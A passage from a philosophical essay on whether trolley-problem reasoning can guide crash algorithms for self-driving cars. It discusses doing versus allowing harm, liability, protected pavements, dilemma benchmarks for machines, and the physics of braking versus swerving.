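The argument depends heavily on its third premise, that a factor still matters when other factors are present. It may well still matter, but less. Keeling cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan's article "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), and its title is a good name for the mistake of treating each factor as contributing a fixed amount that we can measure in one case and add in another.

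Organ donation shows how reasoning from a hypothetical case to a real one can go wrong. In Transplant, many people think the surgeon acts wrongly because he uses the young man's body as a means of saving others. When a willing donor gives up a kidney, the surgeon also uses the donor's body as a means, but almost nobody objects to the operation for that reason. Consent seems to remove the badness of using a person, rather than outweigh it with some other good. The factor that was decisive in Transplant has little or no weight in the kidney donation because of this one difference between the cases.

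Keeling would discard a principle only if we had good reason to think it works in a "radically different" way on the road. That burden of proof is reasonable, but the kidney case suggests that one extra consideration can be enough to meet it. Many such considerations arise on roads. For example, a passenger may have chosen a car knowing how it would behave in a crash, and a pedestrian may have ignored a red light.

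The gas comparison has a similar limit. The ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressures and near the point where a gas turns to liquid, because real particles take up space and attract one another. Physicists discovered this by measuring, but we can't measure where a moral principle stops being accurate. To find out whether killing is worse than letting die by the same margin on a busy road as beside a track, we would have to make further judgments about busy roads.

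This matters for motion planners that add up penalties for each possible path. If engineers gave such a planner a fixed penalty for steering into someone who was not in danger, they would be assuming that doing so is equally bad whoever that person is and whatever they have done. The engineers could instead write a more complicated cost function in which the penalties depend on one another. But they would then need judgments about combinations of factors, and trolley cases leave out most factors and were not meant to provide those judgments.

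The second premise can also fail. Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to driverless cars depends on unsettled questions, such as how we should think of a car's behaviour. If designers cannot tell whether a car that stays in its lane is doing harm, a principle about doing harm is of little use to them.

Keeling is right that trolley cases can refute an overly simple theory and suggest which factors designers should look for. They help much less with deciding how much each factor should count.

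### The trolley problem as a paradox

Königs agrees that a sound principle drawn from trolley cases would be useful for vehicles. It would probably hold for them too, and our verdicts on trolleys could then serve as a check on any proposed rule for cars. But he doubts that anyone will find one. His argument treats the trolley problem as a paradox, that is, a piece of reasoning that seems right at every step and ends in a contradiction. It has six propositions:

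1. In cases like Switch, it is permissible to kill one person to save several.
2. In cases like Footbridge, it is not permissible.
3. So the two groups of cases differ in whether the killing is permissible.
4. The two groups do not differ in any morally relevant way.
5. If they do not differ in any morally relevant way, they do not differ in whether the killing is permissible.
6. So the two groups do not differ in whether the killing is permissible.

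Propositions 3 and 6 contradict each other, so at least one of the steps leading to them must be false. Proposition 5 is very hard to deny. Kamm, like most philosophers who have worked on the problem, denies proposition 4 and tries to identify the difference. Königs calls this an optimistic solution, and says it requires discovering what our judgments about the cases depend on and then showing that it is the sort of thing that could matter morally. If people's judgments turned out to depend on the victims' hair colour, we would stop trusting those judgments rather than conclude that hair colour matters.

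Königs thinks neither step has gone well. Philosophers have proposed many principles, and others have usually soon found counterexamples. He quotes the philosopher Peter Baumann, who wrote in 2022 that no proposed solution had convinced a significant majority of authors.

He also cites an experimental finding by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Most people think it wrong to push the heavy man off the footbridge, but most think it permissible to throw a switch that drops him through a trapdoor onto the track. In both versions, the man dies and his body stops the trolley. Königs finds it very hard to imagine a morally relevant difference between them.

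This is awkward for Kamm in particular. She thinks that a driver may not press a button to tip a heavy man off a bridge, but most of Greene's respondents gave the opposite answer in a very similar case involving a trapdoor. Königs lists her theory among those that cannot accommodate this result. She could reply that these respondents are mistaken, and perhaps they are. But then, to appeal to what most people think about Footbridge, she would have to explain why they are reliable about that case and not about the trapdoor.

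Königs therefore prefers what he calls the pessimistic solution, which is to stop relying on the case judgments behind propositions 1 and 2. This removes the contradiction, even though we still do not know what we were responding to when we made them. He acknowledges that it does not settle when we may sacrifice one person for others, or prove that Switch and Footbridge are morally alike, since there may be some other reason to distinguish them.

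### Should we distrust judgments about cars too?

Königs argues that vehicle dilemmas are a lot like trolley cases, so if our judgments about trolley cases are confused, our judgments about vehicle dilemmas probably are too. In that case, we should give them little or no weight and start from more general judgments instead. His examples include that it is worse to kill many people than few, that people who travel by car should not shift the danger onto pedestrians and cyclists, and that it is more acceptable to kill someone who has broken the traffic rules than someone who has not. He also agrees with the philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White that someone sitting in a pavement café has a stronger claim to be left out of a crash than someone taking part in the traffic.

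One objection is that trolley judgments may go wrong only because the cases leave out so much detail, and that judgments about realistic crashes might be better. Königs answers that nobody has shown this to be the cause. Researchers will probably keep using simplified cases anyway, as the Moral Machine survey did. Realistic cases also add mostly risk and the need to guess what others will do, which people are not known for handling well.

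The other objection is that general judgments may only summarise many judgments about particular cases. We may think hair colour irrelevant only because it has seemed irrelevant in one situation after another. If so, general judgments would inherit the faults of the case judgments. Königs replies that trolley cases and crashes could be only a tiny share of the situations we have generalised from, so a few bad judgments would have little effect. He also points out that our general judgments about trolley cases conflict with our judgments about the individual cases, which could not happen if the general judgments were only summaries.

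These are good answers, but there is a problem with the step from trolleys to cars. Königs says that vehicle dilemmas are too different from trolley cases for a verdict to carry over, but similar enough for unreliability to carry over. These claims are compatible because the second needs less similarity, only that whatever distorts our judgments about trolleys is also present when we think about cars. But on Königs's own account, we do not know what that is. Greene attributes the trapdoor result to personal force, meaning that people react strongly to the thought of shoving someone with their own hands. Königs notes that others have criticised this explanation, but even if it is right, it gives us little reason to distrust judgments about cars, since nobody in a vehicle dilemma shoves anyone.

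General judgments also seem insufficient on their own. Two of Königs's own examples conflict when a car can save three pedestrians by driving into a café, because fewer people would die but the customer killed would have had nothing to do with the traffic. Königs admits that applying such principles takes skill and judgment, but the natural way to find out how much the customer's claim should count is to think about cases.

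Lawlor considers two possible reasons why the car in the road-crossing case should not drive onto the pavement. The people in the road may be at fault, or the pavement may be a place that ought to stay safe. Lawlor then imagines a strong wind that blows two pedestrians into the road while a third stays on the pavement. Nobody is at fault in this version, but Lawlor still thinks there is a strong presumption against mounting the pavement, so fault cannot be the only reason. Here Lawlor applies the method of cases directly to roads and reaches a consideration that makes sense in its own right, as Königs requires. Königs mentions that such a project is possible but suspects that few people will want to take it on.

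Königs's best evidence also comes from comparing cases. Greene's finding troubles us because the footbridge and trapdoor cases are so similar, and we had to compare them to see that something was wrong with the judgments. Comparing cases can be a good way to catch mistakes even if we don't much trust any of the individual verdicts.

Paulo would go further than this. In the manuscript, Königs reports Paulo's view that our trolley judgments can serve as a check on principles even though nobody has a clear solution to the trolley problem. That view has some merit in the case of Transplant. Almost everyone is confident that the surgeon must not operate, and the trapdoor result does not directly affect this judgment. A rule for cars that implied the surgeon should operate would have a serious problem, whatever we decide about the footbridge case.

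### Dilemmas as tests for machines

Some computer scientists have used dilemmas to test whether a machine behaves ethically. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that these researchers misunderstand what dilemmas are for.

In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a measure of performance on it, such as a standard collection of pictures and the proportion that a program labels correctly. To turn dilemmas into a benchmark, researchers collect people's answers and measure how closely a program agrees with them. LaCroix objects that this uses survey answers in place of moral facts. A program that labels a picture of a cat "cat" is correct because the picture shows a cat, whereas a program that swerves when most respondents would swerve has only matched their answers.

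LaCroix thinks a trolley case supports only a conditional conclusion, that if your judgments are of a certain kind, then a certain principle explains them. Foot was looking for such an explanation when she compared the driver and the judge. LaCroix calls it a category mistake to treat cases like hers as test questions. He says a moral dilemma has no right answer, because its inventor designed it to be difficult.

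Many trolley cases are useful because people are confident about the answer. Philippa Foot had no doubt that the driver of a runaway tram should steer towards one person rather than five. She found it difficult to explain why a judge, by contrast, should not have one innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five.

But the objection to benchmarks holds even if dilemmas have right answers, because average opinion might be wrong about them. LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, so public acceptance is the best thing we could measure. He accepts this up to a point, but says researchers should then call what they measure "acceptance". He worries especially that companies might call a car "ethical" because it did well on a set of trolley questions that the field had accepted as a standard.

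This criticism does not rule out a more modest kind of test. LaCroix concedes that if we had established that some moral theory was correct, we could use dilemmas to check machines against it. The same is presumably true of a policy that a regulator or manufacturer has adopted for other reasons. If the policy is that a car must never mount an occupied pavement, it makes sense to simulate crashes in which mounting one would save lives and see whether the car complies. A good result would show that the engineers had implemented the policy, although the policy might still be bad.

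### Using more than one method

In 2023, Nyholm took a more favourable view of trolley cases than he and Smids had earlier. He writes that work on the ethics of crashes could rely only on trolley-like cases and the literature about them, use them alongside other methods, or avoid them altogether. He recommends the second option, combining trolley cases with methods such as the legal reasoning about emergencies that the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio prefers. He also suggests a division of labour in which people who dislike trolley cases can leave them to others.

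Nassim JafariNaimi argues that comparing car crashes to trolley cases imposes a utilitarian way of thinking, in which every moral question becomes a question about numbers. This objection does not depend on any difference between tracks and roads. It may be fair to some of the surveys about cars, but Nyholm points out that Foot, Thomson and Kamm used trolley cases to defend distinctions that utilitarians reject. Hübner and White go back to Foot's and Thomson's early papers because they want an alternative to simply minimising harm.

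Nyholm's pluralism is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when the methods disagree. Königs could accept it and still give case judgments hardly any weight. Pluralism is most helpful when different methods support the same conclusion. Lawlor's judgment that the car should stay off the pavement fits Britain's Highway Code, which requires drivers to keep off it, and the general view that people outside the traffic should not have to bear its dangers. Someone who gave the case judgment no weight would still have these two reasons to accept the rule. Keeling's judgment about the motorcyclist needs the same kind of support, because so far it rests mainly on our intuition about the case.

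## Doing harm, allowing harm and liability when a car is the cause

In Keeling's example the danger comes from a skidding motorcycle, and the autonomous car can avoid getting involved. More often the car itself is the danger. Suppose its brakes fail as it approaches five people, and it can swerve into one. If the car is like the driver in Foot's original case, it will kill somebody whichever way it goes, and should kill as few people as it can. If it is like Thomson's bystander, it only lets five people die by continuing straight, but it kills someone by swerving. Anyone who believes that killing is worse than letting die needs to know which comparison is right, because the two can lead to opposite instructions for the car.

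### Driver or bystander

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, think the designer of a crash algorithm is arguably more like the bystander than the driver, because the designer is in no danger and decides what will happen to strangers. Hübner and White accept that Foot might disagree, because every option available to the driver would injure someone.

But the bystander comes across a trolley that other people set going, whereas a manufacturer itself puts the dangerous object on the road. A better model may be Kamm's driver, who lands beside a switch. Because he started the trolley, he will have killed the five if he does nothing. A manufacturer whose car runs into five people is in much the same position, even if none of its staff took any action at the time of the crash.

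The choice of model matters more if Thomson was right to change her mind in 2008. Everyone Thomson first asked about the driver said he may turn the trolley, and some said he must. She still accepted that verdict in 2008, but no longer thought a bystander may turn it. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a paper critical of her later view, she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution.

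Her argument relies on giving the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. Spelled out, partly following Simkulet (2023), in *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation*, it goes roughly like this:

1. The bystander may let the five die, because morality does not require him to give up his life for them.
2. He may not turn the trolley on the workman instead, because he would be making someone else pay a price that he refuses to pay.
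3. Taking away the third option does not help him. If he would not have paid the price himself, he still has no right to make the workman pay it.
4. So in Switch, where he has only two options, he must let the five die.

Shaver, in *Character and the Trolley*, is not convinced by Thomson's argument. The workman's lack of consent might make turning the trolley wrong, but people already knew he had not consented, and most still thought it worse for five to die. If consent is what matters, the third option also adds nothing to the argument, since Thomson could have pointed out the lack of consent in the original case.

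If the argument depends instead on what the bystander would be willing to do, a saint would be allowed to throw the switch but an ordinary person would not, even though the same workman would die to save the same five people. It seems strange for the workman's protection to depend on the bystander's character.

This second version is less strange for cars, because we can infer from the program what a manufacturer is willing to do. If a car will swerve into a pedestrian to save five people, but will never swerve into a wall to save them when that would kill its own passenger, its maker is prepared to save lives only by sacrificing people outside the car. It is fair to object to this even if Thomson was wrong about Switch.

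Thomson's later view does not imply that a car should never swerve. Hölzer suggests that giving up the intuition about the bystander would in practice mean no longer treating redirection as an option for vehicles, and cites Thomson as having given it up. But she gave it up only for agents who would kill nobody by doing nothing. She still thought that a driver whose brakes have failed should avoid the five, and even that he should kill himself if he can. So her change of mind counts against swerving only if a car that stays on course merely lets people die, rather than killing them.

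### Whose doing is it?

Woollard gives the most developed answer to that question, starting with two cases about a human driver. Bob has a snake bite and will die unless he reaches hospital soon. In the first case, a boulder blocks his road, and he can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Pushing the boulder seems wrong and driving on seems permissible, though Victor dies in both cases.

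On Woollard's account, someone does harm when an unbroken series of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. Bob does harm in the first case because he pushes the boulder, it rolls, and it crushes Victor. In the second case, Bob's only connection with the death is that his car was not in the way. This is a negative fact about something that belongs to Bob, so he merely allows the harm. Woollard thinks the difference matters because our bodies and possessions would not really be ours if others could damage them, or if we had to put them at other people's service, whenever this did some good. So we need both protection from being harmed and permission not to help.

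The driver of an ordinary car can do harm without moving. If your car skids into a pedestrian while you are too frightened to steer, you have still run the pedestrian over. Woollard explains this by saying that we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. Nobody has quite this relationship to a driverless car. The passenger chose the destination, the owner put the car on the road, and the maker determined how it behaves.

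The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed that we do harm through an object when we control it and intend what it does. His example was a man on a train, on his way to rescue five people, who decides not to stop for someone on the track. Woollard agrees that people can do harm through objects, but doubts both conditions. If I watch a log roll towards my enemy, and I could stop it but hope it hits him, I am only allowing the harm. And the frightened driver does harm without intending it.

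Another possibility is that nobody does the harm. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that autonomous machines lack beliefs and desires and are therefore closer to natural disasters than to people. Rain does not violate my rights when it soaks me. On this view, all that matters morally about a machine's effects is how good or bad they are, although its makers may still do wrong by building it. Christian List, however, thinks machines could be agents in the way that companies are.

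Woollard tests the natural-disaster view with two cases. In the first, a trolley is taking a passenger to hospital when the driver sees an innocent person trapped on the track. If the driver stops, the delay will kill the passenger, but otherwise the trolley will kill the trapped person. In the second, a driverless car is taking the passenger to hospital, and the trapped person is on a road too narrow for the car to swerve.

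The trolley driver surely has to stop, even though one person dies either way, so the amount of harm can't be the reason. The likely reason is that continuing would kill the person on the track, while stopping would only fail to save the passenger. Woollard thinks the car must stop too, and that the simplest explanation is the same, so the pedestrian keeps the same protection even without a driver.

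The trolley must stop for people on the tracks even though they have no business standing there. This is a good reply to the objection that the verdict about the car comes from having learned that cars must stop for people in the road. The pair therefore gives us a good reason not to treat driverless cars like the weather, but it helps less in identifying who does the harm. Woollard suspects that our existing concepts may not settle this, and that we may need a convention that treats the owner, the maker or even the car itself as doing what the car does.

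Even without that convention, if a car does harm by driving on into one trapped pedestrian, it presumably also does harm by driving on into five when its brakes have failed. Carrying on and swerving are then both ways of doing harm, as they are for Foot's driver. So the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't justify staying on course and hitting the larger group, though there may be another reason to keep the car off the pavement.

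The distinction between doing and allowing harm still matters when the threat comes from outside the car, but it may apply differently to a car than to a human driver. Keeling thought it would be too demanding to require a car to ram the skidding motorcyclist to save the pedestrians. Woollard asks whom it would be too demanding for. An empty car has no body of its own to protect, and since programmers have to decide what it will do either way, telling it to intervene takes, in principle, no more effort than telling it not to. Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible. But if people agreed that it was, and the law protected owners and programmers, a society could reasonably require empty cars to intervene as a condition of using the roads. Such cars might then lose the permission a human would have to stand by, while pedestrians kept their protection against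 cars that do harm.

This changes if the car has a passenger and can save the pedestrians only by putting itself in the way. Woollard points out that nobody is asking the passenger to do anything, even though the sacrifice seems too much to ask, because the car moves the passenger with it. The apparent permission not to help is therefore a protection against being harmed for other people's benefit, which is close to double effect.

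### Using someone as a means

Paulo and Kirchmair's Microcar case has this form because someone can save the five pedestrians from a runaway car only by steering an occupied microcar into its path. According to Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair judge that nobody may sacrifice the passenger, but concede that no explanation of such verdicts has convinced many philosophers.

Double effect is one candidate, but it depends on what an agent intends. A motion planner may not intend anything, so we need another way to recognise when it uses a person as a means. Thomson's device of making the victim vanish would work here. An engineer could delete one person from a simulated crash and see whether the chosen manoeuvre still achieves its purpose. If a car swerves away from five people and hits one, deleting that one person leaves the five just as safe, so the car did not use that person as a means.

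Now suppose a car with failed brakes can hit either a concrete wall or the back of a small car with a family in it. The planner chooses the family's car because it will crumple and protect the passengers in the car with failed brakes. If the engineer deletes the small car, the manoeuvre fails because nothing is left to stop the vehicle. The planner was therefore using the family's car as a cushion, even if nobody programmed it to. The same test would work on a planner that learned its behaviour from data.

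Awkwardly, the test implies that double effect does not condemn the manoeuvre in the Microcar case. If we delete only the passenger, the empty microcar stops the runaway car about as well as before, so his death is a side effect of using his car. In Footbridge, by contrast, the man's own weight stops the trolley. Woollard describes a trolley version of Microcar, in which the man on the bridge is not heavy but is sitting inside a heavy metal sphere. I doubt that anyone who objects to pushing the heavy man would be happy to push the sphere.

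A defender of double effect could say that using the thing someone is sitting in counts as using that person. Woollard suggests a protection of this kind, against being put at risk inside a resource that others are using. The manoeuvre is also wrong under Kamm's principle, because the collision that saves the five is what kills the passenger. But an absolute protection would be too strong. If a cyclist has fallen in the road, it seems fine for a car to stop behind the cyclist and block the traffic, even though this slightly raises the passenger's risk of being in a rear-end collision. The car, with the passenger inside, then serves as a shield. So the protection must depend on how great the risk is, and neither Footbridge nor the Microcar case helps us decide where to draw the line, because the death is certain in both.

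Current technology is also some way from making the case possible. Paulo and Kirchmair admit that it is "somewhat far-fetched", but they expect connected cars to know the traffic situation all along their routes. Hölzer thinks they greatly overestimate what the technology can do. A rule against using occupied cars as cushions would still be worth having, but it would not resolve most vehicle dilemmas, because in most of them nobody's death helps anybody else.

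### People who have nothing to do with the crash

Hübner and White want to explain why a car should not drive into a café to save people on the road. They begin with Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's rival argument that self-interested people would agree on cars that minimise harm.

Imagine six people who know that a car will threaten five of them and could swerve into the sixth, but who do not know which position each will occupy. If the car stays on course, each has a 5/6 chance of dying. If it swerves, each has a 1/6 chance. Anyone who cares only about surviving will choose the car that swerves. Hübner and White note that the economist John Harsanyi used the same reasoning to defend a utilitarian distribution of goods. With N positions and an equal chance of each, a person's expected utility is

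EU = Σ (1/N × Uᵢ)

where Uᵢ is the utility of position i. This is simply the average utility of the whole group, so a self-interested person who does not know their position will choose whatever makes the average highest.

But this argument would also justify the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery". In Harris's imagined society, whenever two or more patients need organs and none are available, a computer picks a person at random, and doctors kill that person and share out the organs. Everyone has a better chance of a long life under this system, yet hardly anyone would accept it. Gogoll and Müller leave open who counts as affected by a crash, but Hübner and White reply that Gogoll and Müller's argument gives no reason to leave bystanders out, since any of us could turn out to be one.

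Hübner and White propose that a car may minimise harm among the people already involved in an impending crash, but may not draw in anyone uninvolved, even to reduce the number of deaths. They offer two justifications for this constraint.

The first uses Foot's distinction between a negative right not to be injured and a positive right to assistance. Anyone who would be unharmed if the car took no action is uninvolved and has a negative right that the car stay away, while the people in its path have only a positive right to be saved. This would rule out swerving into any occupied lane, pavement or building.

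The second uses an idea from Thomson's first paper on the subject, in 1976. She imagined five railway workmen on the main track who knew the danger and received higher pay for it. On the side track was a picnicker whom the mayor had invited to lunch there, promising that it was safe. If the mayor can turn the trolley, the picnicker has a stronger claim against him than the workmen do, so the mayor should let it continue toward the workmen. Similarly, people in a café have not chosen to take part in traffic and can reasonably expect to be safe, so they have stronger claims than motorists.

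The two definitions agree about the café in an ordinary case, but not about everyone:

| Person | Uninvolved on the rights definition? | Uninvolved on the claims definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer in a café beside the road | Yes | Yes |
| Motorist in the next lane | Yes | No |
| Café customer when the car is already heading for the café | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian blown off the pavement into the car's lane | No | Probably |

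The third row is a serious problem for the rights definition, which would forbid a car that has left the road and is about to hit a full café from steering back into a lane with one motorist in it, because the motorist would otherwise be unharmed. It also isn't clear what "no action" means for a motion planner that is constantly choosing a new path. It might mean holding the steering wheel still, following the lane or braking. Lawlor deals with this by distinguishing what is in a car's path from what is in front of it. On a bend, the car's path follows the curve. That is a sensible default, but it means that who counts as uninvolved depends on lane markings rather than on a natural difference between acting and doing nothing. And if I am right that a car does harm by carrying on, the people in its path have negative rights too.

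The claims definition avoids these difficulties but looks circular. People expect to be safe on the pavement because cars do not drive there. If cars sometimes mounted the pavement to save lives, people would stop expecting to be safe, and their claims would presumably weaken. Some of the other grounds also seem weak. For example, Hübner and White mention that pedestrians do not share the advantages of self-driving cars, but the woman on the pavement may have just been a passenger in one.

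I think the circle is harmless if there is a good reason to have protected places, and there is one, because people who cannot get out of a car's way need somewhere to stand. Once a society has set such places aside, people rely on them, and making an exception at the moment of a crash would wrong them. Lawlor's account works this way, counting a person as in a safe space unless they are somewhere they should not be. A pedestrian who has crossed safely into an empty lane can therefore be protected too, although protecting people on a pavement is less controversial.

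Hübner and White do not choose between their two definitions. They also mention that any such constraint has a practical advantage, because human drivers can more easily predict a car that never enters certain areas than one that will go anywhere if the calculation favours it.

### Those who created the danger

Under the claims definition, people who knowingly enter a dangerous situation have weaker claims. Kauppinen's *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* makes this a separate principle. It argues that, other things being equal, a car should minimise expected harm, ignoring harms that are trivial compared with someone else's. For example, the car should not permanently damage a cyclist's arm to save a thousand parked cars. But this rule no longer holds when some of the people in danger are liable to harm, meaning they have lost part of their protection through their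 own choices.

Kauppinen adapts this idea from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. Liability is different from deserving to suffer, and it does not require bad intentions. People are liable in an unavoidable accident if they were responsible for the dangerous situation and it is possible to shift the risk to them. They count as responsible, at least minimally, if they meet three conditions:

- They were in a position to know that their action created a significant risk of such a situation.
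- They could have done something else without unreasonable cost.
- They acted voluntarily.

Two cases illustrate the first condition. In the first, Tom, Dick and Harry race home from a party, jump over a wall without looking and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer towards Sven, even though doing so would put one life at risk instead of three. In the second, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign and jump a barrier onto a road that they reasonably believe is closed. They have caused the danger just as much as Tom, Dick and Harry did, but they could not have known about it. Here Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one pedestrian.

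That second verdict is hard to reconcile with protecting people on the pavement. Lawlor's car would brake and hit the runners. If the pedestrian is on a footpath, so would a car with Hübner and White's constraint, on either definition of "uninvolved". I find Lawlor's answer more plausible because, although neither the runners nor the pedestrian did anything wrong, the pedestrian was somewhere cars are not supposed to go.

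Kauppinen argues that someone has to bear the risk, and that it is unfair to shift it from the three students to a person who had no part in their choice. It may seem harsh that they should face death for a moment's stupidity, but Kauppinen does not consider this a punishment. Lawlor makes a similar point about people who run out into traffic. If cars swerve to minimise casualties, those people effectively get someone else killed. Kauppinen treats the duty to shift risk as a presumption that other considerations can override. Perhaps a much larger number of reckless people would be enough to override it, but three against one is not.

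The principle is harder to apply when a child runs into the road after a ball and the car can hit the child, hit an adult on the pavement, or crash into a wall and probably kill its passenger. A young child does not understand the risk well enough to meet Kauppinen's first condition, so the child is no more liable than the adult on the pavement. The passenger chose to travel by car and may be slightly liable, in which case the car should hit the wall. If a grown man had run out to save himself half a minute, he would be more responsible than the passenger, and the car should brake and stay in its lane.

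These verdicts are plausible, and they do not assume that a child's life is worth more than a man's, because age matters only as evidence of what the person understood. But even if the law did not ban weighing people's ages, the car would have to recognise the child as a child, and Hölzer reported in December 2025 that current systems cannot do this reliably. It would also need to know whether an adult had been careless, had fallen or was running from an attacker.

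Kauppinen acknowledges this and suggests that human drivers might take over in places where such judgments matter, even if this causes more accidents in total. I doubt this would help much. As evidence that people are good at judging responsibility, Kauppinen says that we resent a subway passenger who shoves us carelessly but not one who loses his balance. We usually have a few seconds to make that judgment, but a driver with a child in front of the car does not, and would probably do no better than a machine that treated everyone in the road as innocent.

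Treating everyone as innocent also has a drawback, because the car would then put the passenger at risk to protect a careless adult as much as a child. Lawlor would avoid judgments of responsibility and rely on where people are. The car would brake and stay off the pavement whether the person in the road was a child or an adult. This gives the child no special protection, but the car does not have to infer what anyone was thinking.

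### The passenger who only chose to ride

Kauppinen argues separately for the passenger's liability, which does not depend on knowing what anyone is thinking. In the example, Jerry maintains his self-driving car carefully, but a freak accident sends it off the road, where it must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry knew, or should have known, that using a car might one day force such a choice, and he could have stayed at home. Janey did nothing that created a significant risk. So a programmer with no special duty to either of them should direct more of the risk towards Jerry.

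A human driver might have a prerogative to save his own life in this situation, but Kauppinen does not think it extends to a programmer. Asking users to accept such a program would not be too demanding either, since they would face a tiny chance of dying, whereas the driver at the edge of the ravine faces almost certain death. Because Jerry is only slightly liable, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's.

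Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin have argued that users are not responsible for the risks their cars pose, because someone whose car crashes acted no differently from other users and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may free a user from blame but not from liability, and compares users to supervisors, who share responsibility for the people under them. This comparison suits an owner who maintains and updates a car, but it hardly suits someone who has ordered a driverless taxi, and it does not suit a child in the back seat at all. A patient on the way to hospital would not be liable either, because it would have been unreasonable to expect the patient to stay at home.

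Better engineering also weakens the argument. Kauppinen does not hold Janey responsible for lying in the park, because the chance that this would force anyone into a choice between lives was negligible. If driverless cars become safe enough, the chance that riding in one would force such a choice may be negligible too. Kauppinen could reply that the severity of the possible harm matters as well as its probability, and that a car is still a heavy machine moving fast among unprotected people. That gives a reason to protect Janey, but the reason is based on the danger the car poses, and the taxi passenger has no more control over the car than she does.

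Woollard suggests that responsibility may matter in a less direct way: a user's responsibility for the risk may be part of what makes the user count as doing harm when the car does harm. An owner who sent the car out might then be in the position of Foot's driver. A taxi passenger probably would not be, and would have a complaint if the taxi drove them into a ravine. The taxi company is more responsible than either the passenger or the sunbather, but the car cannot direct the harm to the company.

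## Whether a car on the road can face a forced choice

The examples so far assume that a car can be unable to avoid hurting someone but still able to choose whom. Many engineers doubt that this happens. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, who said in 2016 that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Engineers who doubt these dilemmas could mean that they are very rare, that the physics of cars makes them impossible, or that a car could not know it was in one. These claims need different evidence, and only the claim about physics would imply that dilemmas never happen.

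### How often

*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) criticises the use of trolley cases for cars on several grounds, but rejects the argument that such cases are too rare to matter. Over enough miles even a very rare situation will occur, and the car will have to behave in some way when it does. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* repeats Samuel Schwartz's calculation that if people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide and a dilemma arises once in 12 billion miles, there will be about 1,000 dilemmas a year.

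Schwartz's rate is only an illustration, but 1,000 is small next to the million or so people who die on the roads each year. Sylvester and Raff (2018), in *What About Applied Fairness?*, argue that delaying self-driving cars until the trolley problem is solved would therefore lead to more deaths. They add that nobody tests learner drivers on their ethics. These are good reasons not to delay a car that is otherwise safe, but they don't justify ignoring dilemmas, which people can work on while the cars are already driving.

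Sylvester and Raff also suggest that if self-driving cars prevented 90% of road deaths, they would prevent 90% of trolley situations too. That doesn't follow, because a careful automated driver mostly prevents crashes that a better human driver could have avoided. The remaining crashes may therefore include a larger share that no driver could have avoided.

### Too little control to choose

Himmelreich argues that a dilemma requires both an unavoidable collision and a car with enough control to determine who gets hurt, and that these conditions are hard to meet at once. Himmelreich assumes that failures tend to occur together, so if a fault leaves a car unable to avoid a crash, the car has probably also lost the ability to choose between victims.

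Suppose the car is working perfectly when a pedestrian appears in front of it, and it must hit either the pedestrian or a wall. At low speed it may have time to steer toward either one, but hitting the wall would only injure the passenger, whereas the car might kill the pedestrian. The harms are unequal, unlike those in a standard trolley case. If the car is going fast enough for hitting the wall to kill the passenger, it probably cannot steer away from the pedestrian in time.

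Himmelreich cautiously raises this as a worry that depends on engineering facts. The worry is most convincing when the choice is between a pedestrian and a passenger. A car that must hit either one pedestrian or three need not be going fast enough to kill its passengers, because cars can kill pedestrians at speeds their passengers easily survive.

Sylvester and Raff think mechanical failure is one of the most likely causes of a dilemma, and they doubt that a faulty car could carry out a solution even if it had one. Whether it could depends on which part has failed. If the brakes fail but the steering still works, the car is in the position of Foot's tram driver, who cannot stop but can choose a track.

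A collision can also be unavoidable while the car is fully under control, if every path the car could take ends in one. The paths it can take depend largely on its tyres.

### Why a car should usually brake in a straight line

Davnall considers a well-maintained car that will hit something, though not another vehicle, whether it brakes in a straight line or swerves while braking. Davnall argues that such a car should always brake in a straight line.

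The danger comes from the car's momentum, so the car should slow down as much and as quickly as it can. Davnall cites a study by Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander in which a pedestrian's risk of dying at an impact speed of 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

A car can brake or turn only by pushing against the road through its tyres, which can supply a limited force before they start to slide. Braking and steering share this limited force, which Davnall compares to a budget. A car that uses some of its grip to steer has less left for braking, so it will be going faster if it hits something. If braking and steering together require more force than the tyres can supply, the tyres slide, and sliding tyres grip less well than rolling ones.

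Because braking and steering forces act at right angles, they combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle:

(braking)² + (steering)² ≤ (total grip)²

A car that uses half its grip for steering therefore still has about 87% of its full braking. But a skidding car is harder for other people to predict, and it may spin and be hit on the side. Davnall cites figures from D. C. Richards on the driver's risk of death. At an impact speed of 30 mph, the risk is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in an impact on the driver's side. At 40 mph, the figures are 17% and 85%.

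Bends might seem to need an exception, because a car that brakes hard in one may leave its lane. Davnall replies that cars should already be going slowly in tight bends, and that designers can make them slow down further where lanes are narrow.

### Stopping and swerving distances

A simple calculation gives an idea of when swerving could help. Suppose that a car has 7.85 m/s² of grip, which is reasonable for a dry road, and that it must move 2 m sideways to miss an obstacle. If *v* is its speed, *a* its grip and *w* the sideways distance, then:

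- Distance needed to stop = *v*² / 2*a*
- Distance travelled while moving sideways = *v* × √(2*w*/*a*)

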